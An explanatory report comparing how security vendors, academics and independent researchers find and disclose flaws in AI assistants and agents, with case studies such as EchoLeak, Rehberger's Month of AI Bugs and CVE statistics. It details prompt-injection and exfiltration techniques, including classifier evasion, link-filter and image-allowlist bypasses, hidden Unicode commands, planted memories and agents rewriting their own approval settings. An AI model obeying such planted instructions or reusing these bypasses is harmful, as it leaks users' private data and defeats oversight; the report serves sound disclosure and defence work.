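# The security impact of commercial AI vulnerability research compared with academic and independent work

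## Who looks for flaws in AI systems and how a finding is made public

AI vulnerability research is the search for weaknesses in AI systems that an attacker could use, for example to steal a user's files or make an assistant send messages its owner never asked for. These systems are mostly chatbots, office assistants, coding tools and agents built on large language models. Agents carry out tasks in several steps with access to email, documents or a company's software. In this report, "product maker" means the company or project that makes such a product and can repair it.

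People outside the companies that develop AI systems find many of the flaws that become public. Some work for security vendors, which sell security products or services and publish flaws they find in other companies' AI systems. Others belong to university groups. Independent researchers work for neither and publish under their own names. It is hard to tell which group does the most for security, because they have different funders, publish in different places and leave different evidence of their work. A count of patches, vulnerability records or academic citations captures only one kind of evidence.

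### Prompt injection and exfiltration

Much of this research concerns prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to a basic property of language models, their inability to reliably tell trusted instructions from data they are only supposed to process. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in a web page, document or email that the model later reads for another user, who becomes the victim, and one planted page can reach every user whose application retrieves it.

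Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message comes from an attacker. Below an ordinary greeting, the attacker has written instructions in white text on a white background to find the latest message about a bank account and add its contents to the web address of a picture. The assistant passes the worker's request and all the emails to the model as a single run of text. If the model follows the hidden instructions, its summary includes the picture's address with the account details attached. The worker's device then sends those details to the attacker's server when it tries to load the picture.

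Moving private data out of a system to an attacker in this way is called exfiltration. The attack is zero-click because the worker never clicked on anything the attacker sent. It may fail because the model ignores the paragraph or the product refuses to load pictures from unknown addresses, and an email that works once can do nothing the next time. That unpredictability matters when the product maker has to decide whether a report is real.

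### Who the finders are and what they gain

Some security vendors sell only AI security. HiddenLayer, of Austin, Texas, raised $100 million in September 2026, according to *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026). Zenity, an Israeli firm, sells a platform that monitors customers' AI agents and checks their actions against company policy. SiliconANGLE's *Israeli startup Zenity bags $125M in funding to build the security layer* (2026) put its total funding at $185 million. Noma Security's *Noma Named a Market Shaper in Gartner® Emerging Market Quadrant* (2026) describes the company as an "enterprise AI and agent security platform". Aim Security sold similar products until the network security company Cato Networks bought it in September 2025. Older firms with broader businesses also publish AI flaws, including Trail of Bits, which audits software; Varonis, which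 sells data protection; and Trend Micro, known for antivirus software.

Customers and investors pay for all this, and published research helps to win both. For example, Cato Networks bought Aim after Aim's researchers had found EchoLeak, a zero-click flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. SiliconANGLE (2025) mentioned the discovery as part of Aim's "credentials in AI security", and SecurityWeek gave the flaw's official vulnerability number in an article that also described Aim's products. It is not known how much the research added to the price. Cato Networks (2025) explained the deal, its first acquisition, as a way to expand its own platform. A vendor that sells protection for agents benefits when buyers believe that agents are dangerous, so it has a reason to choose alarming findings and describe them in alarming terms. The same commercial interest also leads it to pay staff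 who can spend weeks examining a product that businesses use.

University researchers live on salaries and research grants, and they gain publications, citations and career advancement from their work. Groups at ETH Zurich and at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Saarbrücken, a public research institute that for practical purposes belongs in this category, study attacks on language models. So do Brodt and three colleagues, who between them hold posts at Ben-Gurion University, Tel Aviv University, Harvard and the University of Toronto. Their paper is an example of what academic credit tends to reward. It sorts thirty-six studies and incidents into seven stages of attack and proposes the name "promptware" for malware that works through prompts, but it reports no new flaw in any one product.

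Johann Rehberger and Simon Willison are two of the best-known independent researchers, and neither makes a living selling security products. Rehberger writes the blog Embrace the Red. According to his *Speaker Profile* from the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, he built teams at Microsoft and Uber that tested their employer's own systems by attacking them, and he now directs such a team at the games company Electronic Arts. Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) notes that people who find flaws can earn bounties from product makers. Rehberger can too, but his more visible reward is reputation.

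Willison is a programmer who uses his blog to explain and name weaknesses more often than to reveal new ones. He publishes an unusually full list of his income: weekly sponsorship of the blog since February 2026, donations through GitHub, consulting, and one day's work a week for Prime Radiant, an applied AI laboratory. Apart from one declared payment for time spent at an OpenAI preview, he takes no payment from AI developers, though he often receives early access to their models and free use of them. He says he resisted sponsorship for a long time, and he describes it as a way to offset the cost of not taking a full-time job (Willison, 2026). He calls his credibility "one of my most valuable assets" (Willison, 2025). An independent researcher can thus have commercial ties too, though they are smaller and, in this case, easier to inspect.

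Members of any group can also collect a bug bounty, a product maker's reward for reporting a flaw privately. Microsoft paid $17 million to 344 researchers in one year (Microsoft, 2025). The following year it paid $20 million to 562 researchers, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports*, so the average fell from about $49,000 to about $36,000. Those figures cover every Microsoft product, and the sums for AI alone are modest. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported that Google had paid a little over $430,000 for flaws in its AI products by the time it set up a separate programme for them, with a top reward of $20,000 before bonuses. Bounties on that scale can reward a good month's work but could hardly support the research staff of a company like Zenity.

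### The sorting rule

To compare the groups, we assign each finding to the one under whose name it first appeared, regardless of the finder's training or later career.

Researchers from ETH Zurich founded Invariant Labs, which the security firm Snyk bought in 2025. Work published under the company's name counts as vendor research, and papers that the same people published from the university count as academic. Vendors therefore get credit for some work that rests on publicly funded training.

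Joint teams fit these categories less well. In 2025 Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of the Technion and Or Yair of the vendor SafeBreach published attacks on Google's Gemini assistant that began with a calendar invitation. Such a finding counts as joint. Rehberger works for Electronic Arts, but the company sells games and he publishes his findings on his own blog, so they count as independent. If he worked for a vendor and published them on its website, they would count as the vendor's.

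Research staff at AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google form a fourth group, which has to be counted separately because their employers make products as well as find flaws, and because they have early use of models that outsiders may get later or never. Their role is growing. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which such companies may issue official vulnerability numbers for flaws they discover in other people's software, provided that a human has validated each one. Outsiders who only use an AI model as a tool stay in their own group. For example, the cloud security firm Wiz used models from Google and OpenAI, along with a tool of its own, to find a serious flaw in the programming language PHP in August 2026 (Willison, *51 posts tagged “ai-security-research”*), and that finding counts as a vendor's.

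Giving credit to whoever publishes first has a drawback with no easy solution. A researcher who keeps a flaw secret, as promised, while the vendor fixes it can lose the credit to someone who found it later and made no such promise.

### From private report to publication

Coordinated disclosure is the usual custom in computer security. The finder tells the product's maker privately and delays publication for an agreed period, called the embargo, while the maker prepares a fix. No single authority enforces this custom. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require no particular disclosure policy and only list common elements, such as a reasonable attempt to contact the maker, an embargo and an agreed publication date.

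The product maker's staff then triage the report, deciding whether the flaw is real, whether it falls within the scope of their programme and how serious it is. The criteria for AI products are still settling. OpenAI (2026) accepts a report of prompt injection or exfiltration through a third party's text if the attack succeeds at least 50% of the time. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. It also accepts reports of harmful behaviour that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability, so a finder can receive a reward for something the maker never classes as a vulnerability. Microsoft offers between $1,250 and $8,000 for a report of "inference manipulation" in its office assistant, depending on severity and the quality of the report, and nothing at the lowest severities. Makers set bounty payments at this stage, based on their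 judgement of the report under their own rules.

AI tools have made vulnerability reports easy to produce, which has put triage under strain. In October 2026 Google stopped taking product vulnerability reports through the bounty programme for its open-source software. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributes the decision to a surge of invalid, AI-generated submissions, and Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, notes that Google had warned of hallucinated bugs in March. Some projects receive better reports. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, and Willison quotes his estimate that about three quarters had some merit. Both cases concern ordinary software, but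 good reports on AI products have to get through the same kind of queue.

If the maker confirms the report, it fixes the flaw, and the resulting patch can serve as a measure of impact. The patch may be an update that customers install. But many AI products run on the maker's own computers, where the maker can make a server-side fix that requires nothing from customers. Such a fix has no public record unless the maker or the finder writes about it.

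A CVE is a public identifier for one software vulnerability, issued under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs, assign these identifiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* counted 502 CNAs at the end of March 2026. Many are product makers, and under the CVE Program's rules the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the maker, has the first chance to assign. If the flaw is already public and the maker refuses or does not respond for 72 hours, a body higher up in the programme decides. If the flaw is still private and the maker says it is not a vulnerability, the finder must open a dispute. MITRE, a non-profit that acts as a CNA of last resort, accepts requests directly from finders when the maker is unwilling or cannot be reached.

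The rules recommend a CVE for any vulnerability that is public or soon will be. They also recommend disclosure where a flaw could do significant harm or where anyone besides the maker has to act. A CNA may not refuse merely because the product is a cloud service or uses AI, but a flaw fixed quietly on the server can still go without a number. A CVE record therefore often reflects the product maker's decision as well as the finder's work, and the number may come late. The rclone maintainer reported that GitHub, which assigns CVEs for his project, used to take two or three days and now takes three to four weeks. More than 700 people registered for a July 2026 forum on AI-enabled discovery, and the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) list the growing volume of reports among the community's concerns there.

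The disclosure of a PHP flaw illustrates the whole sequence, although PHP is not an AI product. Wiz found the flaw on 19 August 2026 and reported it on 24 August. The PHP project acknowledged the report four weeks later, on 21 September, and released the fix on 21 October, the day Wiz published. The CVE numbers leaked on 20 October despite an embargo, and the project brought its release forward by a day. Calif, another firm that had reported the problems, also broke the embargo by mistakenly publishing a video of its attack.

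The remaining measures apply only once a finding is public, as a blog post, conference talk or paper. Other researchers may then cite it, the editors of a security framework (a shared catalogue of attacks or defences) may add an entry, and other people may adopt a name or defence that the finder proposed. Attackers, however, may exploit a flaw before anyone reports it or long after it is repaired. The US government keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, usually called KEV, but a flaw can enter it only if somebody has noticed the attack.

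### Flaw classes and instances

All of these counts depend on the definition of a single flaw. Indirect prompt injection is a flaw class, a kind of weakness that recurs across products. A hostile email that works against one company's assistant reveals an instance, one occurrence of the class in one product. CVE records describe instances, since the CVE Program defines a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product".

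If the same email works against assistants from three makers, the flaw should get three CVE numbers under the rules when the products do not share the vulnerable code, and one when they do. The researcher who first described the class gets no number for a general description, because it names no affected product. Rehberger, who posts as wunderwuzzi, often writes about one product at a time, such as Anthropic's Claude controlling a computer (October 2024), ChatGPT (January 2025) and an Anthropic connector for Slack (June 2025). Each post reports a flaw that a particular maker could fix. Such work can steadily lead to patches and CVE numbers even if it never identifies a new class of flaw. A paper that describes a class may receive no CVE number, even if it is cited hundreds of times.

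A developer can fix one instance of a flaw in an afternoon by blocking images from unknown addresses, but this does not fix the underlying weakness, which is that the assistant cannot distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's.

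## What gets fixed after a disclosure

When a product maker confirms a flaw, its response can protect users fully, partly or not at all. A server-side fix reaches every user at once, while a software update protects only the customers who install it. Either kind of fix may block one route of attack and leave others open. Some makers only change their documentation to warn users of the remaining risk. Others reject the report, and the finder must then keep quiet or publish a flaw that attackers can still exploit.

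### EchoLeak

Aim Security's researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. Copilot answers a worker's question by searching that person's email, files and chats for relevant passages and giving those passages to a language model along with the question, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Only people inside the organisation can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can email them, so an outsider can add text to the material Copilot searches.

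*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim's team got past Microsoft's safeguards one at a time. Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injection. The team got its email past the classifier by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot.

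The attack took effect only when the worker asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the attacker's email. Such a search typically compares the meaning of the question with that of stored passages, so a short email on a single subject would seldom come up. Aim's team wrote a long email, expecting the system to split it into pieces, and repeated the instructions under headings on likely subjects such as onboarding and leave. The team did not know exactly how Copilot's search worked, but the email came up for questions on various topics.

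The instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and add it to a web address belonging to the attacker. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter recognised only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the notation Copilot uses for formatting. The filter missed links written with the address on a separate line, which Markdown also allows. The worker still had to click a link for the attack to work, but an image written the same way needed no click because browsers load images automatically.

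Microsoft also restricted the Copilot page to loading images from a list of approved sites. The attacker's server was not on the list, but many of Microsoft's own services were. The team first found a SharePoint service that would forward the image request to the attacker, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. It then found a Teams service that did the same without an invitation. When the browser requested the image from Teams, Teams passed the data to the attacker. The email also told its reader never to refer to it, citing compliance reasons, so Copilot did not list it as a source.

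Aim called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability, a claim that depends on how one treats earlier attacks.

*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes the repair based on an interview with Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder. His team spent about three months examining Copilot and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Aim withheld its research until the repair was complete and published it on 11 June. Gruss considered five months very slow and attributed part of the delay to finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new kind of flaw to them. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, dates the server-side fix to May, so the repair itself took about four months. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw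 had not affected any customers.

Outsiders can see little of what Microsoft changed. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a copy of the official CVE record, lists Copilot as an exclusively hosted service and gives no version number for the flawed or repaired software. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips separately written links and embedded images from outside content, and that customers reportedly have new options to restrict its use of external messages. These measures block the routes that Aim used or limit what reaches the model, but they do not fix the underlying weakness.

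Gruss told Goldman that a lasting repair would need a redesign, because agents handle trusted and untrusted text in the same "thought process". His company sold protection for agents in the meantime, so he had a reason to call the problem fundamental. But Willison (2025), who has no such product to sell, makes the same diagnosis in a link post with the same title as Ravia's report.

### The Month of AI Bugs

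EchoLeak involved only one flaw and one maker. In August 2025 Rehberger published 29 posts as The Month of AI Bugs, all of which appear in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*. Most concern coding agents, which read a programmer's files, write code and run commands. Because one person reported similar flaws to many makers within a few months, the makers' responses are unusually easy to compare.

A count made for this reference covers 14 of the 29 posts and ten products. Seven of the flaws were fixed and seven were unfixed. A flaw counts as fixed if the maker had released a repair for the reported attack by the time of the post. It counts as partly fixed if the repair covered only some of the reported routes, but none fell into this category. All others count as unfixed, including those where the maker never confirmed a repair. The 14 posts are not a random sample, so the even split is not an estimate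 for the whole series.

| Product and maker | Posts | Outcome at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Filesystem server (Anthropic) | 3 | Fixed by software update |
| Amp (Sourcegraph) | 5, 16, 17 | Fixed |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | 12 | Fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer (Amazon) | 19 | Fixed in 13 days |
| Kiro (Amazon) | 26 | Fixed within three weeks |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 1 | No confirmed fix |
| ChatGPT Codex (OpenAI) | 2 | Refused on the day of the report |
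| Devin (Cognition) | 6, 7, 8 | Acknowledged, then no answer |
| OpenHands (All Hands AI) | 10 | Acknowledged, no fix |
| Jules (Google) | 15 | Not fixed |

Rehberger may not deserve credit for every fix. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) records a July update to Anthropic's server for what appears to be the flaw in post 3. It credits Elad Beber of the security vendor Cymulate, who had reported the flaw independently.

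Most of the repairs were small. Amp could edit the file that listed which commands it could run without asking, so a comment hidden in source code could make it add a command to the list and then run it. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that Sourcegraph fixed this within days. Amazon Q Developer asked for permission before running most commands but treated a file-search command as harmless, although that command can start other programs. Amazon then required approval for it, judging by the code changes Rehberger saw.

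Amazon asked Rehberger to delay publication for about four weeks so that it could assign a CVE number, but then declined to assign one because the attack "first requires system compromise". In Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, Rehberger writes that he does not understand this reason, since his attack needed only a planted comment in a file. Amazon also repaired Kiro quickly without issuing a number, according to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*. Anyone judging this work by CVE records would miss both fixes.

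Among the unfixed cases, Cognition, the maker of Devin, was the least responsive. In Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, Rehberger paid $500 for a month's access and got the agent to download and run malware after reading a web page. *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* adds several ways of stealing passwords and keys. In *AI Kill Chain in Action*, Devin opened its own files to the internet. Cognition acknowledged these reports within days of receiving them in April 2025 but did not answer his later questions, and he published after more than 120 days. All Hands AI had even longer to fix OpenHands. Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* lists a private report on 13 March, one acknowledgement, and publication on 10 August.

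OpenAI's coding agent Codex could connect to a preset list of 71 internet domains, one of which belonged to Microsoft's cloud service, where anybody can rent a server. Rehberger rented one and used it to take control of the machine Codex was working on. He writes in Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* that OpenAI closed his report as "Not Applicable" the same day. Internet access was off by default and OpenAI's documentation warned of the danger, so the company had in effect left the risk with customers who turned access on.

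Halfway through the month, Willison (2025) noted in *The Summer of Johann* that makers had not fixed an alarming number of the flaws after 90 or 120 days. He suspected that fixing most of these would have made the tools much less useful. The cases in the table largely fit this explanation. An extra approval prompt takes Amazon's customers only a moment, but an agent such as Devin, which works unsupervised, loses much of its appeal if it has to stop and ask.

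The drawbacks of a repair cannot explain Google's delay in protecting Jules from hidden commands. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes "tag" characters that are invisible to people but that some models read as instructions, so an attacker can hide a command in text that looks innocent. Sourcegraph fixed the problem in Amp by cleaning the input, apparently with little effect on users, and OpenAI removes the characters before they reach its models, as Rehberger notes in Embrace The Red's *Amp Code: Invisible Prompt Injection Fixed by Sourcegraph*. Yet Google had not fixed its Gemini models more than a year after the first report, which left Jules and every other application built on them vulnerable, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*.

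The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Rehberger's post on All Hands AI's agent had a small influence on the company. Four days after the post, the company published Brennan (2025), *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents*, which concedes that an agent able to read untrusted material and take destructive actions is open to attack, and discusses ways to reduce the risk. Such advice is useful, but users have to apply it themselves.

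### Fixes after academic papers

University researchers also get products changed, often by attacking something other than the way a single product handles email or web pages. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss et al., 2024), from Ben-Gurion University, showed that an eavesdropper could partly read encrypted conversations with chatbots. Most chatbots sent their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Encryption hid the text but not the size of each message, which revealed the length of each token. The researchers trained a language model to guess the text from the sequence of lengths. It reconstructed 29% of answers accurately and identified the topic of 55%. OpenAI and the internet company Cloudflare responded by adding random padding to the messages so that their size no longer matched the length of the text.

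In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) extracted part of OpenAI's models through the company's paid API. A language model's last step multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a matrix *W* to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary. Because the vocabulary is much larger than *h*, the lists of scores lie in a space of only *h* dimensions. An attacker who collects more than *h* lists can find *h* by counting the independent directions among them, and can then recover *W* up to an unknown *h*-by-*h* transformation. The API did not return complete lists, but customers could raise the score of a chosen token and see the probabilities of the highest-scoring tokens, which let an attacker reconstruct the lists through repeated queries. The attack cost less than $20 for two of OpenAI's smaller models. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs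 to make the attack harder.

This paper is only partly university work, since its lead author worked at Google DeepMind and his co-authors included researchers at ETH Zurich, other universities and OpenAI itself. *Invitation Is All You Need*, the joint work described earlier, is a 2025 paper by Nassi, Cohen and Yair on calendar invitations that carry hidden instructions. When the user asked Google's Gemini assistant about the day's appointments, the assistant read the invitation and could then, for example, delete events or operate lights and shutters in the user's home. The team told Google in February 2025 and published in August. By then Google had added several defences, including classifiers for planted instructions and a request for the user's confirmation before sensitive actions. These defences do more than block one wording of one invitation, but they still depend on the classifier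 detecting the attack or the user reading the confirmation request.

People remember papers that changed well-known products, so three successes are weak evidence of how often academics get a fix. Some academics have been ignored. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) recount how Boucher and colleagues told makers of commercial language software that a single imperceptible character could disrupt it. Boucher's team received little response, and most of the makers did not fix their products at the time.

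### Why makers refuse reports

Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Large model developers were much better prepared than average. About half of them addressed AI and only 8% had no channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine-learning platforms that had none.

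Of the 14 policies that took a position on prompt injection, 10 (71%) accepted reports of it, compared with 3 of 11 (27%) for jailbreaks. Policies were more likely to accept reports of flaws they described by their consequences. All nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Nine of ten accepted reports of model extraction, the kind of theft that Carlini and colleagues carried out. Google accepts them because, according to its policy, its models contain valuable intellectual property. These samples are small and describe only what companies promise. Companies may also fix flaws that their policies don't mention. The coding tool Cursor had no rule on AI flaws, but its maker repaired one that let an attacker run commands through prompt injection.

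Among the makers that excluded AI flaws, eight said that the flaw had no demonstrable impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that the results could not be reproduced reliably, four that they accepted the risk as low, and two that they had no way to patch it. Some of these objections are reasonable. A jailbreak, for instance, may affect only the session of the person who typed it, and it is hard for an engineer to test a fix for an attack that works one time in twenty.

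Johann Rehberger's experience with ChatGPT's memory feature, described in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, suggests that a flaw is more likely to be fixed when the finder demonstrates its consequences. In May 2024 he reported that an attacker could plant false memories in the assistant through prompt injection, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue. In June he submitted a complete attack, in which a planted memory made ChatGPT send the user's conversations to an outside server from then on, and OpenAI fixed the product in September. A finder who can spend another month building a full demonstration thus has an advantage, which favours vendors with paid research staff.

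Reports from commercial firms and programmes are also sometimes refused. Four such reports on OpenAI's Codex products in 2026 led to two repairs and two refusals. The Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to the makers, reported one of the flaws in February. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour in April and a week later rejected the report as out of scope for its bounty programme. The Initiative replied that it did not want a bounty and asked when a fix would come. OpenAI then said that the flaw lay outside the default Codex product. Zero Day Initiative (2026) published the flaw as unrepaired and advised users to limit their use of the product. OpenAI's bounty rules, which set what it will pay for, also seem to have shaped its decision about what to fix.

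Cymulate reported a different flaw that month, in the command-line version of Codex. OpenAI closed the report as "Not Reproducible" because the malicious file had not run in its own test. Cymulate says that it reproduced the attack on several Windows machines and that the flaw was still unfixed on 20 May. This account comes only from Cymulate, which sells security testing.

OpenAI took the other two reports more seriously. It fixed an email leak that PromptArmor, another security vendor, disclosed to it in April, and a flaw in how Codex handled its configuration files, which was reported through the hacking contest Pwn2Own. The public advisory for the Codex flaw came just over three months after the report, with a software update and a CVE number, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026).

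### How repaired flaws come back

The email leak that PromptArmor found used an image to send data out of the conversation, a method OpenAI had known about for three years. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) described Roman Samoilenko's version of it in April 2023, and Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI the same month. In December 2023, OpenAI began checking image URLs before ChatGPT loaded them, but only in the web version, and the iPhone app remained vulnerable until later.

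The check could be bypassed because it trusted certain domains, including one where anyone can rent storage from Microsoft and read a log of every request. Rehberger reported this and a few other bypasses in October 2024. Some still worked the following August, when he wrote Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. By then ChatGPT could also access users' past conversations, so a leak that once exposed a single chat could expose many. Underhill's *ChatGPT Bugs Put Private Data at Risk* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the security vendor Tenable published seven more flaws and attack techniques for ChatGPT, several of them ways to steal private data.

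OpenAI made several repairs over this period, and each protected people from a particular attack, but the same kind of leak remained available to attackers by one route or another. A count that gave every repair equal weight would still show steady progress.

Kiro's history is shorter but similar. In August 2025 Amazon fixed the flaw that let planted text rewrite Kiro's settings and add an MCP server, a program that gives an AI agent extra tools. In July 2026 Fishbein (2026), working with Eran Segal of Kodem Security, reported that instructions on a web page could make Kiro rewrite its MCP settings and run an attacker's code without a suspicious approval prompt. Amazon built Kiro to require human approval for risky actions, but both attacks bypassed that requirement by changing a file Kiro was allowed to edit.

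Microsoft's Copilot products have had the same problem since EchoLeak. In 2026 the security vendor Varonis published two more chains of flaws in them, named Reprompt and SearchLeak. Reprompt worked against the consumer version of Copilot and needed only one click on a genuine Microsoft link. The link's address contained the attacker's instructions, which Copilot treated as a question from the user. Copilot's protection against leaks applied only to the first attempt at a request, so the attacker instructed it to do everything twice. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026. The EchoLeak fix would not have stopped this attack, which involved no email and no separately written link.

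A maker can block many routes for leaking data at once instead of one at a time. Salesforce's agent had a flaw much like EchoLeak. Its page trusted an expired domain, which researchers bought and used to receive customers' data. According to Willison, Salesforce corrected the list of trusted sites and then added a mechanism that stops the agent from producing links to untrusted addresses. The agent could presumably still follow planted instructions, but an attacker would have far fewer ways to collect the results. Even a careful design of this type can fail. Willison had admired how Anthropic built Claude's web-reading tool to prevent leaks, but in 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in it.

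### The Cathedral dispute

Disclosure policies also set limits on what finders may do. Piao and colleagues found that 73% of the policies that mentioned AI included rules of engagement, and 67% included a safe harbour, which promises researchers some protection from legal action. In October 2026, Anthropic and a security startup, Cathedral, disagreed over whether Cathedral had followed such rules.

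Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intruders had not obtained model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

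The attackers used the agents to break into ordinary office systems, so this case, unlike EchoLeak and Rehberger's reports, does not involve a flaw in an AI product. The two companies' interests are still familiar. A startup that sells security benefits if the break-in seems dramatic, while a company that holds customers' data benefits if it seems minor. Both accept that Cathedral got in and that some customer details were exposed, but they still disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral had permission to go as far as it did.

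## What CVE counts show and whether attackers used the flaws

Many repairs to AI products leave no public trace, but CVE records are public and can be counted. The count measures how many flaws people found, reported and had numbered, not how many flaws attackers used. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures from Talos, Cisco's threat research unit. Published CVEs rose 105% in a year, while additions to KEV, the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, rose 37%. Microsoft's October 2026 release carried 1,415 advisories, compared with an average of about 100 a month before June. Attackers had exploited one of the flaws in the October release. Talos attributes the surge to AI models examining old code and expects it to level off.

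Those figures cover software of every kind. Counts for AI products have the same weakness and some of their own.

### Who gets a number and who gets the credit

Like many product makers, OpenAI assigns CVE numbers for its own products, following a published policy (OpenAI, 2025). It generally assigns them to exploitable, important flaws in software it distributes. It generally does not assign them to server-side issues, and never does so for misconfigurations or fixes that only add a further layer of defence. The policy does not cover jailbreaks or other problems with model behaviour. A flaw that OpenAI fixes on ChatGPT's servers will therefore normally get no CVE number, even if it exposed many people.

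One reason not to assign CVE numbers to flaws fixed on the server is that the numbers help customers find out what to update, and these fixes leave them nothing to install. But the CVE Program has a special tag for records about products that exist only as hosted services, and Microsoft gave EchoLeak a number although Copilot is such a service. A CVE count can therefore include a leak in Microsoft's assistant and omit a similar one in OpenAI's. Anyone who mostly tests hosted assistants, whether a vendor or an independent researcher such as Rehberger, will have fewer CVE numbers than the work deserves.

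A CVE record's description must not name the finder, and the assigning organisation can leave the separate credits field empty. OpenAI credits people on request, by name, alias or employer. Because a record may name a person, a company, a bounty programme or nobody, sorting the CVE list into vendors, academics and independent researchers would require reading the advisories one at a time.

A finder's CVE total also depends on how the assigning organisation divides the flaws, so two researchers who do the same amount of work can end up with quite different totals. Under the CVE rules, problems that the maker can fix independently should get separate numbers, but an organisation that is unsure whether two problems are separate should assign only one. If a fix is incomplete, the organisation may issue a new number for what remains or keep the old one.

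### TrendAI's count

The largest count comes from *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by TrendAI, which belongs to the security vendor Trend Micro. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues analysed a database of 330,239 CVE records in January 2026 and identified 6,086 flaws in AI systems disclosed from 2018 to 2025. Of these, 2,130 dated from 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024, while CVEs in general grew by 17.9%. AI flaws made up 4.42% of all CVEs that year, the highest share so far.

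The report's totals of 6,086 AI flaws and 330,239 CVEs overall cover different periods. Its yearly figures for 2018 to 2025 add up to 224,808 CVEs, so the larger total must include records from other years. AI flaws made up about 2.7% of the CVEs in those eight years, rather than the 1.8% implied by the two totals.

| TrendAI category | CVEs, 2018–2025 | Share of the 6,086 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU and AI hardware | 3,127 | 51.4% |
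| Machine-learning frameworks | 1,624 | 26.7% |
| LLM tools and applications | 1,243 | 20.4% |
| AI model security | 876 | 14.4% |
| AI data pipelines | 755 | 12.4% |
| Agentic AI | 363 | 6.0% |
| AI supply chain | 114 | 1.9% |
| MCP servers | 102 | 1.7% |

Just over half of the flaws are in software for graphics processors (GPUs) and other AI hardware, such as Nvidia's drivers. Most are memory errors that let an attacker who already has some access to a machine gain more. They matter to companies that rent out GPUs, but many of these drivers also run on computers not used for AI. Agentic AI and MCP servers, the categories closest to the work of Aim Security or Rehberger, contain far fewer flaws.

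The categories overlap, so their totals add up to 8,204, about a third more than the number of separate flaws. TrendAI used a keyword search to pick out candidate records, then a language model to check them and assign categories. Searching by keyword alone produces a fair number of errors. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) used keywords to select 295 security advisories on GitHub, and 35 of them turned out to concern packages unrelated to language models. The language model's check should remove many such errors from TrendAI's data, but it can also introduce new ones.

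The count may also rise for reasons that have little to do with danger. Recorded AI flaws rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, but Girnus and colleagues call the spike artificial because a single audit caused it. In that audit, Google systematically searched for flaws in TensorFlow, its machine-learning framework.

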